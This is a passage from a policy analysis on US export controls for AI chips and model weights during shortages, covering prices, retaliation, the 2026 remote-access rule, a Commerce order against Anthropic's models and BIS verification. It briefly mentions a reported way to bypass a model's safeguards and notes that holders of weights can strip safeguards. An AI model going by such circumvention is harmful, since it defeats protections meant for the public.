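Brookings argues that a right of first refusal would lower the prices American chipmakers can get. A foreign buyer who knows that an American may take over the deal at the last minute has less reason to negotiate seriously. Foreign chipmakers could also learn from public notices what their American rivals were offering. With less revenue, American companies would have less to invest in new chips and factories. Amazon and Microsoft give money to Brookings, though here it is arguing against a bill that Microsoft supported.

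This loss should be small during a real shortage, because other customers are waiting. A shortage rule should also allow exports again once demand weakens. The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal would have applied permanently, so Brookings' objection is stronger against that act than against a temporary control.

Even without a queue, a partial restriction might cost the seller nothing. With an elasticity of −1, total spending in each market stays the same when the number of chips changes. In the example with 1,000 chips, Americans spend $21 million and foreigners spend $9 million both before and after the restriction. Nvidia sells fewer chips abroad but charges more for each. A complete ban, however, would eliminate the $9 million in foreign sales.

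Lower rents are a greater danger to data centre companies. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building a megawatt, spread over five years, at $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year. The cheapest of the five-year contracts, between the data centre company IREN and Microsoft, earns $9.7 million per megawatt a year. If rents on new contracts like this fell by 10 percent, to $8.7 million, they would barely cover the lowest estimate. A company earning $40 million per megawatt on short contracts could absorb a much larger fall.

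Supporters of a restriction can reply that even very high prices raise output very little in the short run. JPMorgan expected shipments to grow to 23.3 million chips in 2027, 43 percent more than in 2026, and most of the necessary factories must already exist or be under construction. A six-month restriction would hardly change that output. But investors in a new memory plant must consider the next ten years. Memory makers earn much of their profit in shortages, and if they expect governments to hold down prices in every shortage, they will build less.

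### How restrictions spread

An export restriction in one country gives other countries a reason to impose their own. When a large exporter keeps grain at home, the world price rises. Food prices then rise in other exporting countries, which limit their exports too, while importers cut tariffs or build stocks, which adds to demand. Each measure may help the country that takes it, but together they raise the world price further and cancel much of the benefit.

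Will Martin and Kym Anderson (2012), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation during Commodity Price Booms*, estimated that exporters' restrictions and importers' tariff cuts together caused 45 percent of the rise in the world price of rice between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30 percent of the rise in wheat. These figures are approximate because they depend on a model of what prices would otherwise have been. The policies raised the price of rice more than that of wheat partly because countries trade only a small share of the rice they grow, so a few export bans can remove much of the supply on the world market.

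AI chips have even fewer suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make most of the memory, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Any of their governments could respond to an American restriction by restricting exports of its own. South Korea has a stake in American chip exports, since Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to its government and companies.

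If the United States stopped all exports and South Korea withheld enough memory to reduce world chip output by 10 percent, the American price would fall by 22 percent instead of 30 under the table's assumptions. But if the ban covered only a country that bought 5 percent of the chips, a 5 percent fall in output would cancel the benefit to American buyers. China controls many of the minerals used in electronics, though it doesn't make the memory Nvidia needs.

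Governments have used chip supplies in this way before. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan still approved shipments, and Japan lifted the measures in 2023. In October 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, which makes simple chips, and within days China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Carmakers soon had to cut production because they ran short of these chips, which often cost less than a dollar each.

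Allies would hesitate to go so far. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC would lose sales to some of their best customers, their factories use American equipment, and South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence. Allies also want the AI chips that their companies help to make, but a complete American export ban would remove this last reason for restraint. A quota that left them a reliable share of the chips would give them less reason to retaliate.

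### The market after the November 2026 rule

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 as a security measure, not a response to shortage. But it made some chips unavailable to Chinese customers, so it roughly tests the model. In the following weeks, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers, falling rents and "a sudden overhang of supply". Other reports were more mixed, partly because they measured different things.

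*SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gave Ornn's prices for completed rentals. The SemiAnalysis figures in 凤凰网 cover new contracts for the B300 and the GB300, a version paired with Nvidia's own central processor. Parekh reported asking prices at SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which rents out large numbers of chips. EconoTimes quoted "implied" rental prices for a single week.

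| Report | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX资讯, from Ornn | Completed rentals, from each chip's peak to 23 November | B300 −24%, H200 −16%, B200 −8.8% |
| 凤凰网, from SemiAnalysis | New B300 and GB300 contracts, November | −10% |
| Parekh, from SemiAnalysis | SpaceX's asking rents for small groups of Blackwell chips | −20% to −35% |
| EconoTimes | Implied rents, week to 28 November | B200 +4.7%, B300 −5.7%; H100 and H200 also rose |

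The rule can't have started the fall in Ornn's prices. The B300 peaked in mid-October, the B200 on 8 November and the H200 on 11 November, all before the rule took effect. But some of the pressure on Chinese customers had begun earlier too. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was already requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. It also reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack in China had risen sharply to $2.8 million. These price changes match the model's prediction that prices rise for the buyers cut off and fall elsewhere, but the timing doesn't rule out other causes.

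#### Chips released by the rule

There is good evidence that the rule released some chips. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers, and quoted the head of the broker Liquid Compute as saying they were "trying to broker it into the US". American customers can rent these chips over a network without moving them. A day later, Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of B300s had gone on sale, which the seller GPU Mart attributed to the rule.

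The rule also left new servers without buyers. Nvidia blocked shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Supermicro told customers in those countries they couldn't ship servers already on order. These blocked shipments could explain some of the unsold servers, even if American demand hadn't fallen.

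SemiAnalysis estimated that the rule had released about 300 megawatts of computing that foreign customers used to rent. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that is 150,000 chips, or about 1 percent of the industry's 2026 output. If all of them went to a short-term rental market that held a tenth of all chips, rents there would fall by about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that SemiAnalysis recorded. However, the match depends on a guess about the size of that market, and the rule was not the only source of new supply.

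Nvidia's partners were preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts. Together they are about twelve times as large as the supply released by the rule. Most of this capacity was due in 2027, but it could lower rents on contracts signed in November, because customers who can wait won't pay much more for chips now. SemiAnalysis also thought that earlier prices had been unreliable because so few contracts were signed, so part of the 10 percent fall may reflect a return to normal trading.

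#### Credit and demand

Credit was tight before the rule. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that by early November investors wanted a return of 15 to 16 percent on CoreWeave's new bonds, compared with about 7 percent on most of its existing debt. Borrowing a billion dollars at the higher rate costs at least $80 million more a year. Companies that can't afford this buy fewer servers, which helps explain why some were unsold. But fewer new servers should eventually raise rents, so tight credit explains the fall in rents only if indebted owners cut prices to find customers quickly. The rule also tightened credit further. Nanos and colleagues report that banks put loans on hold for data centre projects linked to Chinese tenants.

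Demand for some chips had weakened. 自由時報 reported in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below Ornn's price at the time. Some startups were also trying to rent out servers they didn't need. But a laboratory may give up H200s because it has newer chips, so Anthropic's decision alone doesn't show that it wanted less computing power.

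In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected groups. SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s that were already running for its own use. Musk has an interest in persuading customers that chips are still scarce, but SpaceX's price cuts fit his account, because they applied to small groups of chips and brought their rents down to about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying.

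The rule therefore probably added to a fall in prices that new supply and weaker demand for some chips had already started. It also helped the smaller customers that the GAIN AI Act's sponsors wanted to protect, because much of the new capacity was available on shorter contracts. By early December a customer could reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. A temporary shortage control might push owners further towards short contracts, because they would want their chips back once foreign customers could rent them again.

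## Can the same condition be applied to model weights?

A shortage of AI chips can't justify a limit on exporting model weights, because a company that sends a copy abroad still has the original. A supply condition could make sense for *hosted access*, where customers send requests over a network to a model running on the provider's chips, because those chips can run short. But the best way to relieve such a shortage may be to let the weights run on chips abroad, in which case a supply rule would favour the exports that security officials most want to stop.

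If Nvidia sells 1,000 chips to a company in Oslo, 1,000 fewer are available to American buyers. An American laboratory that sends the same company a model's weights can still serve its American customers as before. A backlog of orders for weights can't build up either, because making another copy takes only as long as transferring a file.

An American company may still lose a competitive advantage when weights go abroad. Suppose a Boston drug company designs molecules with a model that its Swiss rival can't get. If the rival obtains the weights, the Boston company loses its lead, but it can use the model as much as before and at the same price. The price might even fall if a host in Zurich began selling access to Americans. A test of shortage or price would therefore not detect the Boston company's loss. Congress wrote in ECRA that national security requires technological leadership, and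 a government might restrict weights on that ground. It would then have no reason to lift the restriction when chips became plentiful.

### Foreign users and fixed capacity

Each request to a hosted model takes up chip time, so foreign users can crowd out American ones. Suppose a provider's 100,000 chips in Ohio can answer 100 million requests a day, and Americans want to make 80 million and foreigners 50 million. With no restriction, the provider turns away the same share of each group's requests.

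| Policy | American requests answered | Foreign requests answered | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.5 million | 38.5 million | None |
| Americans first | 80 million | 20 million | None |
| Ban on foreign use | 80 million | None | 20 million |
| No restriction, with a copy of the weights on 40,000 chips in Norway | 80 million | 50 million | 10 million |

Giving American users priority provides them with all the capacity they want. Banning foreign use gives them nothing more and leaves a fifth of the capacity idle. A government that wanted to protect American users during a shortage should therefore require priority for them rather than ban foreign use.

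Even priority may achieve less than the table suggests. Many foreign users are awake when Americans are asleep, and turning them away then doesn't free any capacity for Americans at midday. The provider could also use the capacity it saved to train its next model, unless the rule required it to serve customers.

A price trigger would be hard to set. Phillips found that the price of tokens fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. A trigger based on what customers pay for hosted models might therefore have stayed off all year, even though chips were scarce.

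### The White House and Mythos

In April 2026 the White House came close to applying a supply condition to a model. Anthropic was letting about 50 organisations test Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and wanted to admit about 70 more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the administration objected partly because it feared misuse and partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) also reported the concern about computing power.

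Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But The Next Web reported that the company was considering raising money partly to pay for infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, so the worry about compute was at least plausible.

The reported objection applied to American and foreign organisations alike. It would have put the government ahead of every other customer, which is more like the priority for defence orders under the Defense Production Act than an export control.

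### Running the weights on chips abroad

In the last row of the table, the provider copies its weights to a Norwegian data centre with 40,000 chips. The Norwegian chips answer 40 million foreign requests, and Ohio easily handles the remaining 10 million along with all the American ones. Foreign users get more than under any of the other policies, and Americans lose nothing.

This works only if the chips are already in Norway or if Ohio lacks the electricity to run new ones. Otherwise, Nvidia has to make 40,000 new chips, which join the same queue as American orders and could have handled just as many requests in Ohio. Using chips that are already abroad also displaces other work, perhaps for American renters.

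Exporting weights can also increase foreign demand for chips. A foreign data centre that can run a leading American model earns more from each machine, so its operator can bid more for new ones. But if the government also limits chip exports, the higher bids can't draw more chips out of the country. A government that cared only about domestic supply might therefore restrict chip exports but allow weight exports.

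Security officials have reason to prefer that a model stay on the provider's own machines, where the provider can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer who misuses the model. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration followed this security reasoning when it introduced the first American control on model weights in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model's full abilities, and that further copies would be hard to stop.

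The rule covered closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporting their weights to any country would have required a licence, which officials would normally have refused outside the United States and 18 partner countries. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls.

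The same rule put no new limits on hosted access. During a shortage of computing power, a supply rule would instead restrict foreign use of hosted models and leave exports of the weights unrestricted.

The two aims were compatible for close allies. Companies based in the 18 partner countries could have used a licence exception if they met certain security standards. The Norwegian data centre in the example could have qualified, since Norway was a partner country. BIS also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve approved foreign customers well.

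The rule contained one condition that would have changed with the market. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, because nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one. As published models improved, older closed models would have become exempt without a new decision by officials, although someone would still have had to compare the models. This condition is more sensible for weights than a shortage, because it depends on whether a restriction can still keep anything from a rival.

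Nobody ever had to comply with the control. Exporters had until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster noted that this also removed the export classification for model weights.

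### Weights trained on exported chips

The January 2026 chip rule contains a narrower restriction. If a Chinese buyer plans to rent out its H200s, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed on the licence, or without authorisation from BIS. They must also promise not to give military users and other prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

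Read literally, the clause would stop a Chinese startup from publishing a model trained on rented H200s, since publication transfers the weights to everyone. This would be difficult to check, because nobody can tell from a file of weights which chips produced it. The clause is also unrelated to American supply. The rule's protection against delays to American orders covers only chips, and a Chinese company that shares a model doesn't delay anyone's order.

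### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public after blocking it from cybersecurity tasks. The order applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the text in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). It therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

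Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*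 (2026).

He gave Anthropic no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought it exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

The stated grounds for the June order did not include supply. Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported. When Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The administration had questioned Anthropic's computing power in April, but there is no sign that this influenced the order.

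On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, under a second letter that Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, according to DW.

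A shortage rule would at least need to state a condition for ending. This order had none and applied "until further notice". Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### Telling American users from foreign ones

Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. If a shortage rule had the same effect, Americans would lose the service that the rule was supposed to preserve for them.

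A supply rule can tolerate more mistakes than a security rule, however. One hostile user who gets access may do serious damage, but a few misidentified customers use only a little capacity. Suppose the provider in Ohio gives Americans priority and mistakes a tenth of the foreign requests for American ones. It gives priority to 85 million requests instead of 80 million. That is still within its capacity, so every American request gets an answer. Billing addresses and network locations might be accurate enough. The rule could also define domestic users by where they are, as the January chip rule does, so that a Canadian engineer working in Ohio would keep access.

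The legal basis for any such rule is doubtful. BIS long held that remote access is not an export, including remote access to software, as long as the user received no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that the June letter assumed the opposite. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority. The November 2026 rule on data centres serving Chinese companies narrowed the old position but did not abandon it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

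An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The letter's withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide. A limit based on shortage would be more vulnerable to such a challenge, because the government could not rely on the security grounds in Lutnick's letter and Congress did not include shortage among ECRA's purposes.

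### Why published weights stay published

A government can turn hosted access off and on quickly. Anthropic received Lutnick's order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models that night. The provider controls the machines, so a user who loses permission has no copy of the model to run.

Weights in a foreign data centre are harder to withdraw. If the American developer operates the machines, it can delete its copy when a restriction begins and send another when the restriction ends. If the developer has given the weights to a foreign customer, it can demand deletion but can't be sure that no backup remains.

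Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them, and no later order can remove every copy. If a laboratory publishes a model in April and a shortage triggers export controls in June, users abroad will already have the file and can run it for as long as they have chips. Controls that depend on a shortage can therefore cover hosted access and unreleased weights, but not weights already published.

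The government could delay the publication of new weights during a shortage, but this would be counterproductive. Published weights let foreign users run a model on their own chips instead of competing for the provider's machines in the United States. A delay would prolong that competition. It would also prevent American universities from running the model on their own chips, because a developer can't publish weights only to Americans.

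The threat of a delay could also lead developers to rush to release their models. Chip exporters who expect a restriction can ship only what they have in stock, but a developer can publish a model the day before the restriction begins, and foreign users will still have the weights after the shortage ends.

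## How could officials check that the condition is met?

Officials can check how many chips a company has shipped and which of its American orders are late if they can see its order book. They can't observe what a factory would have made without an export, so they have to estimate that part of the condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has few people to do the checking. Its licence reviews often take so long that a six-month restriction could end before officials decided on an application.

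Almost all the evidence comes from the seller. Nvidia holds the order book, quotes the delivery times and earns money from the export.

### From certificate to shipment

Suppose Nvidia applies in March to send 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company under the January 2026 rule. It first reports how many H200s it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and the cap is 50 percent of that number. Auditors could check the number against invoices and delivery records, but outsiders have to guess it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that the cap would allow almost 900,000 chips, while IFP, another think tank, estimated up to a million. Those figures imply American shipments of about 1.8 million and 2 million.

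Invoices may not show where the chips ended up, because server builders can put them into machines for customers in several countries. Auditors would need the server builders' records too. Even a small error in the count could lead officials to approve too many exports. BIS approved 879,868 chips for China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Suppose they had all been H200s and the limit had been 900,000, half of the 1.8 million chips counted as American. If 5 percent of those 1.8 million had really gone abroad, the correct limit would have been 855,000, and BIS would have approved too many.

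Nvidia must also support its promise not to delay American orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security pledged to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certificate by any method it considers appropriate, so it could ask for the order date, promised delivery date and actual delivery date of every American order. These dates would show which orders were late, but not whether the Chinese sale caused the delay.

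*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that BIS can't verify the promise unless a customer with a late order complains and can show that the delay is linked to exports. Few customers could show this, because licences are normally confidential. A Texas hospital waiting for B300s wouldn't know that Nvidia had sent H200s to China that month. BIS could help by publishing monthly export totals for each chip, though competitors would learn something about Nvidia's business.

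The clause on foundry capacity is the hardest to check, because it concerns production that "would otherwise" have gone to American users. Officials could instead check whether the factories had spare capacity, which is simpler. An export order probably displaced something if TSMC's production lines were full, but probably not if they were partly idle. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (December 2025) described supply as so tight that extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers". Under those conditions, an exporter would have had trouble signing the foundry clause honestly unless the chips were already in stock. But the simpler test would still need data from TSMC, and it would block some exports that only displaced chips for other foreign buyers.

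The evidence also gets older during the review. In a survey described below, companies that mainly export to China reported a median review time of 210 days. At that pace, BIS would decide on a 1 March application in late September, using supply data from the winter. BIS sped up its review of some H200 applications, but circumstances can still change between approval and shipment. Inquisitr reported that the Pentagon added some approved Chinese buyers to its list of alleged military companies after BIS had cleared their licences.

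The laboratory test before each shipment doesn't cover American supply. BIS could require the exporter to file a current list of overdue American orders with each test result. This would take little work, since the exporter already has the data, and it would be more useful than a statement made months earlier.

Officials can learn the most after the chips have been exported. Exporters generally have to keep their records for five years, so an auditor could compare promised delivery dates with what actually happened. Officials can then punish an exporter for a false certificate, but they can't bring the chips back.

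### The risk of a wrong certificate

Law firms told exporters to prepare for such an audit. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advised companies to update their American sales figures regularly and to keep production forecasts and reports on factory use. Companies would probably also need written assurances or analyses showing that production for China wouldn't take capacity from American orders. Baker McKenzie also advised clients to document both points.

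The law firm Morgan Lewis warned that a buyer's written assurance doesn't protect an exporter who ignores signs that it is false. In many of the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. The firm was writing about who would use the chips, but the same reasoning could apply to claims about domestic supply. If a production manager had emailed colleagues that a Chinese order would delay deliveries to Texas, the company could hardly claim that it didn't expect the delay.

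ArentFox Schiff called the problem "certification risk" and expected licences to go to exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply". In its paperwork estimate, BIS allows 29.7 minutes per application, which leaves little time for work on foundry capacity. Tom's Hardware expected smaller chip companies to lose out under the rule, partly because meeting its conditions would be costly and slow.

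The lawyers' advice makes verification easier, because careful exporters will have a file ready when BIS asks. But each company will fill its file with evidence it thinks justifies the export, so an auditor would also want the internal forecasts and emails it left out.

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that total fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, recently settled for $252 million. That is about a tenth of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter, so a fine of this size would hurt but might not outweigh the sales. Losing future licences could be a stronger threat.

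The cases Kessler listed concerned goods or software that went to the wrong place or the wrong customer, which investigators can often prove from shipping records. None involved a false statement about supply. To punish a false foundry certificate, investigators would have to prove what TSMC would have done with the capacity.

### Passing or blocking the test without smuggling

A seller could hide a delay to American customers by quoting them a longer delivery time than it needs. For example, it could quote 40 weeks for an order it could deliver in 26, fill a Chinese order first, and deliver the American chips in week 38, apparently two weeks early. BIS could guard against this by comparing delivery times for orders placed in the same month. If Chinese customers received their chips after 20 weeks and Americans after 38, the seller would have to explain why. There may be an innocent reason,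 such as the Chinese customers ordering an older chip that was already in stock. BIS would need audited order data from every seller, and staff who understand chip production well enough to judge the explanations.

A company could order chips to create a false backlog and block a rival. Counting only orders with a non-refundable deposit would make this more expensive. At $30,000 a chip, a 25 percent deposit is $7,500. But under the GAIN AI Act's backlog test, one overdue order could block an entire export, so the company could stop a sale of 10,000 chips by risking $7,500. If each overdue chip blocked the export of only one chip, the company would have to risk $75 million to stop the same sale.

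Deposits would also burden the buyers that the act's sponsors wanted to help. A university ordering 400 chips would have to pay $3 million up front and might wait most of a year for delivery. BIS could accept a smaller deposit from universities that showed they had funding and a site with power, but officials would then have to check those claims too.

The January rule protects customers in the United States regardless of who owns them, so a foreign company could gain priority during a shortage by buying through an American subsidiary. A Norwegian company, for example, could move its order from Oslo to a subsidiary in Ohio and let its Norwegian staff use the chips over a network. The purchase would also raise the cap on exports to China by one chip for every two installed in Ohio.

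BIS could require buyers to disclose their parent companies and main users, and give priority only to buyers that mostly serve Americans. Buyers would have to monitor their customers, and the mix of users could change every week. The requirement would also penalise foreign companies whose American employees use the chips, and it might discourage them from building data centres in the United States.

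**Buying at home to resell abroad.** An American dealer could order chips as a domestic customer and then resell them to a country for which no export licence is required. The resale would be legal unless the shortage rule covered it, whereas smuggling chips to forbidden buyers is illegal. In the earlier example of a partial restriction, chips cost $27,100 in the United States and $40,000 abroad, so the dealer would make $12,900 on each chip before other costs.

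A resale limit could require buyers who received priority to keep the chips in the country for a year and report their serial numbers. These buyers could still sell to other Americans. But chips that owners can't sell abroad are worth less as collateral, so the limit would make borrowing harder for small cloud companies.

### Who would do the checking?

Kessler testified to Congress that BIS's enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle. The agency asked for a large increase for fiscal 2027, and *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives figures for its total budget.

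| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The request would bring the agency to 1,077 positions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Those positions would include 38 engineers to help with licence decisions and criminal cases. The engineers could judge whether an H200 and a B300 compete for the same parts. Most of the new enforcement staff would be agents who investigate violations, but a supply rule would also need accountants and people who know how chip factories plan production.

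BIS already has trouble with more basic checks. Salehi (2026) recounts in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* that the agency's inspector general found BIS wasn't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up, even though an official can physically inspect a chip's destination.

Licence reviews are slow too. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes a survey of American technology exporters between January and March 2026. The legal limit for a decision is generally 90 days, and the average in 2023 was 38. In the survey, 56 percent of companies reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. That gap is too large to dismiss, although only 31 companies gave substantive answers and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

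These delays could turn a limited restriction into something close to a ban. Suppose BIS required licences for chip sales to friendly countries during a shortage, and the requirement lapsed after six months. With reviews taking more than 180 days, a Canadian university that applied on the first day would get an answer after the restriction had ended. Even if officials had intended to approve the sale, the university would have waited as long as if they had refused it.

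Hiring more staff would not remove every cause of delay. CSIS's *Management Matters* attributes delays to an instruction that the under secretary, Kessler, must review every application. It adds that the only reliable way to get a decision is for a senior executive to meet him in person, which favours companies like Nvidia over small exporters. BIS has also told staff not to keep up contact with industry, which makes it harder for officials to learn normal delivery times or hear from customers whose orders are late.

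BIS could have independent accountants check order books at the exporter's expense, much as it already relies on outside laboratories to test chips. The January rule bars laboratories from having a financial interest in the sale and lets BIS disqualify one at any time. The same safeguards would suit accountants, although an accounting firm that hoped for repeat business might still be reluctant to disappoint its client.

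### Switching a restriction on and off

A rule about affiliates of blacklisted companies shows how much trouble a temporary change can cause. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters generally can't supply with controlled goods without a licence. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended these restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by organisations on the list. The change took effect immediately, with only a narrow temporary exemption. The law firm Fenwick explained that this was difficult for exporters who didn't have ownership records to hand.

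Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that companies would submit 245 fewer licence applications as a result. The restrictions would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

Companies therefore still had to take the rule into account. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the suspension a "temporary reprieve" and advised clients to keep mapping who owns their customers. Thomson Reuters suggested that companies prepare for the rule's return and identify deals they had delayed or restructured because of it. Blank Rome, another law firm, pointed out that the suspension could end early if relations with China worsened, and that companies had to decide whether to keep using the checks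 they had just set up.

The restrictions did not return in November 2026 because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended their suspension to 10 January 2027. It filed the notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), on 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end, and the extension took effect on 9 November. BIS gave no reason in the notice, but on 9 November China announced a matching two-month extension of the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also linked the American decision to the truce.

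Exporters had known the date for a year, but they learned only days beforehand that nothing would change. They then had to prepare for January. A shortage rule with a published threshold would help them predict whether a restriction was coming. But it would also encourage them to ship early, and a sudden shortage could still surprise them.

#### Chips on the way

When a restriction starts, some chips will already be on a plane or in a foreign warehouse. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let shipments under way on 15 May finish under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June, according to PRIA's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. A shortage rule could allow a week instead of a month, because chips can travel by air in a few days and a longer period would give sellers more time to rush them out.

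The restriction is harder to apply to contracts already signed. A customer that has received 20,000 of 50,000 chips may have built and powered a data centre for all of them. If the restriction cancels the rest, the customer pays for empty space. The rule could instead postpone deliveries, let the customer keep its place in the queue and allow it to reclaim its deposit if the delay lasted more than a few months. American buyers would then get chips sooner without permanently increasing their share, but the seller would need cash for any refunds.

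#### Customs and compliance software

Exporters and customs officers also need to know whether a licence can be used on a particular day. BIS would have to announce each change clearly, and companies would have to update the software that holds or releases shipments. Many chips never cross the American border, so the seller's software would be the main control on them.

Short notice makes mistakes and excessive caution more likely. BIS filed its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster noted that the rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted buyers headquartered in America if exporters reported the sales. Nvidia halted shipments to four of those countries. A shortage rule could cause a similar interruption each time it took effect, even for sales it still allowed.

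BIS could reduce the disruption by changing the restriction only on four fixed dates a year, with two weeks' notice. But it might then have to wait up to three months to respond to a shortage, and sellers would have two weeks to export their stock before a tighter restriction took effect.

#### Foreign buyers' trust

Foreign buyers may not wait for a restriction to end. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of companies said they had lost business because of licence delays, and 62 percent said the delays had damaged relationships with customers. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus (2026), cites an August survey by the U.S.-China Business Council in which 82 percent of companies with delayed licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order.

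Both surveys asked exporters, who want faster approvals, and neither was limited to AI chips. The H200 offers more direct evidence. Beijing let in H200s under its own import licences in August 2026, more than eight months after Trump announced the sales. By then, James reported, Chinese suppliers had taken much of the market. Beijing had encouraged this by restricting imports, so American delays were only part of the cause.

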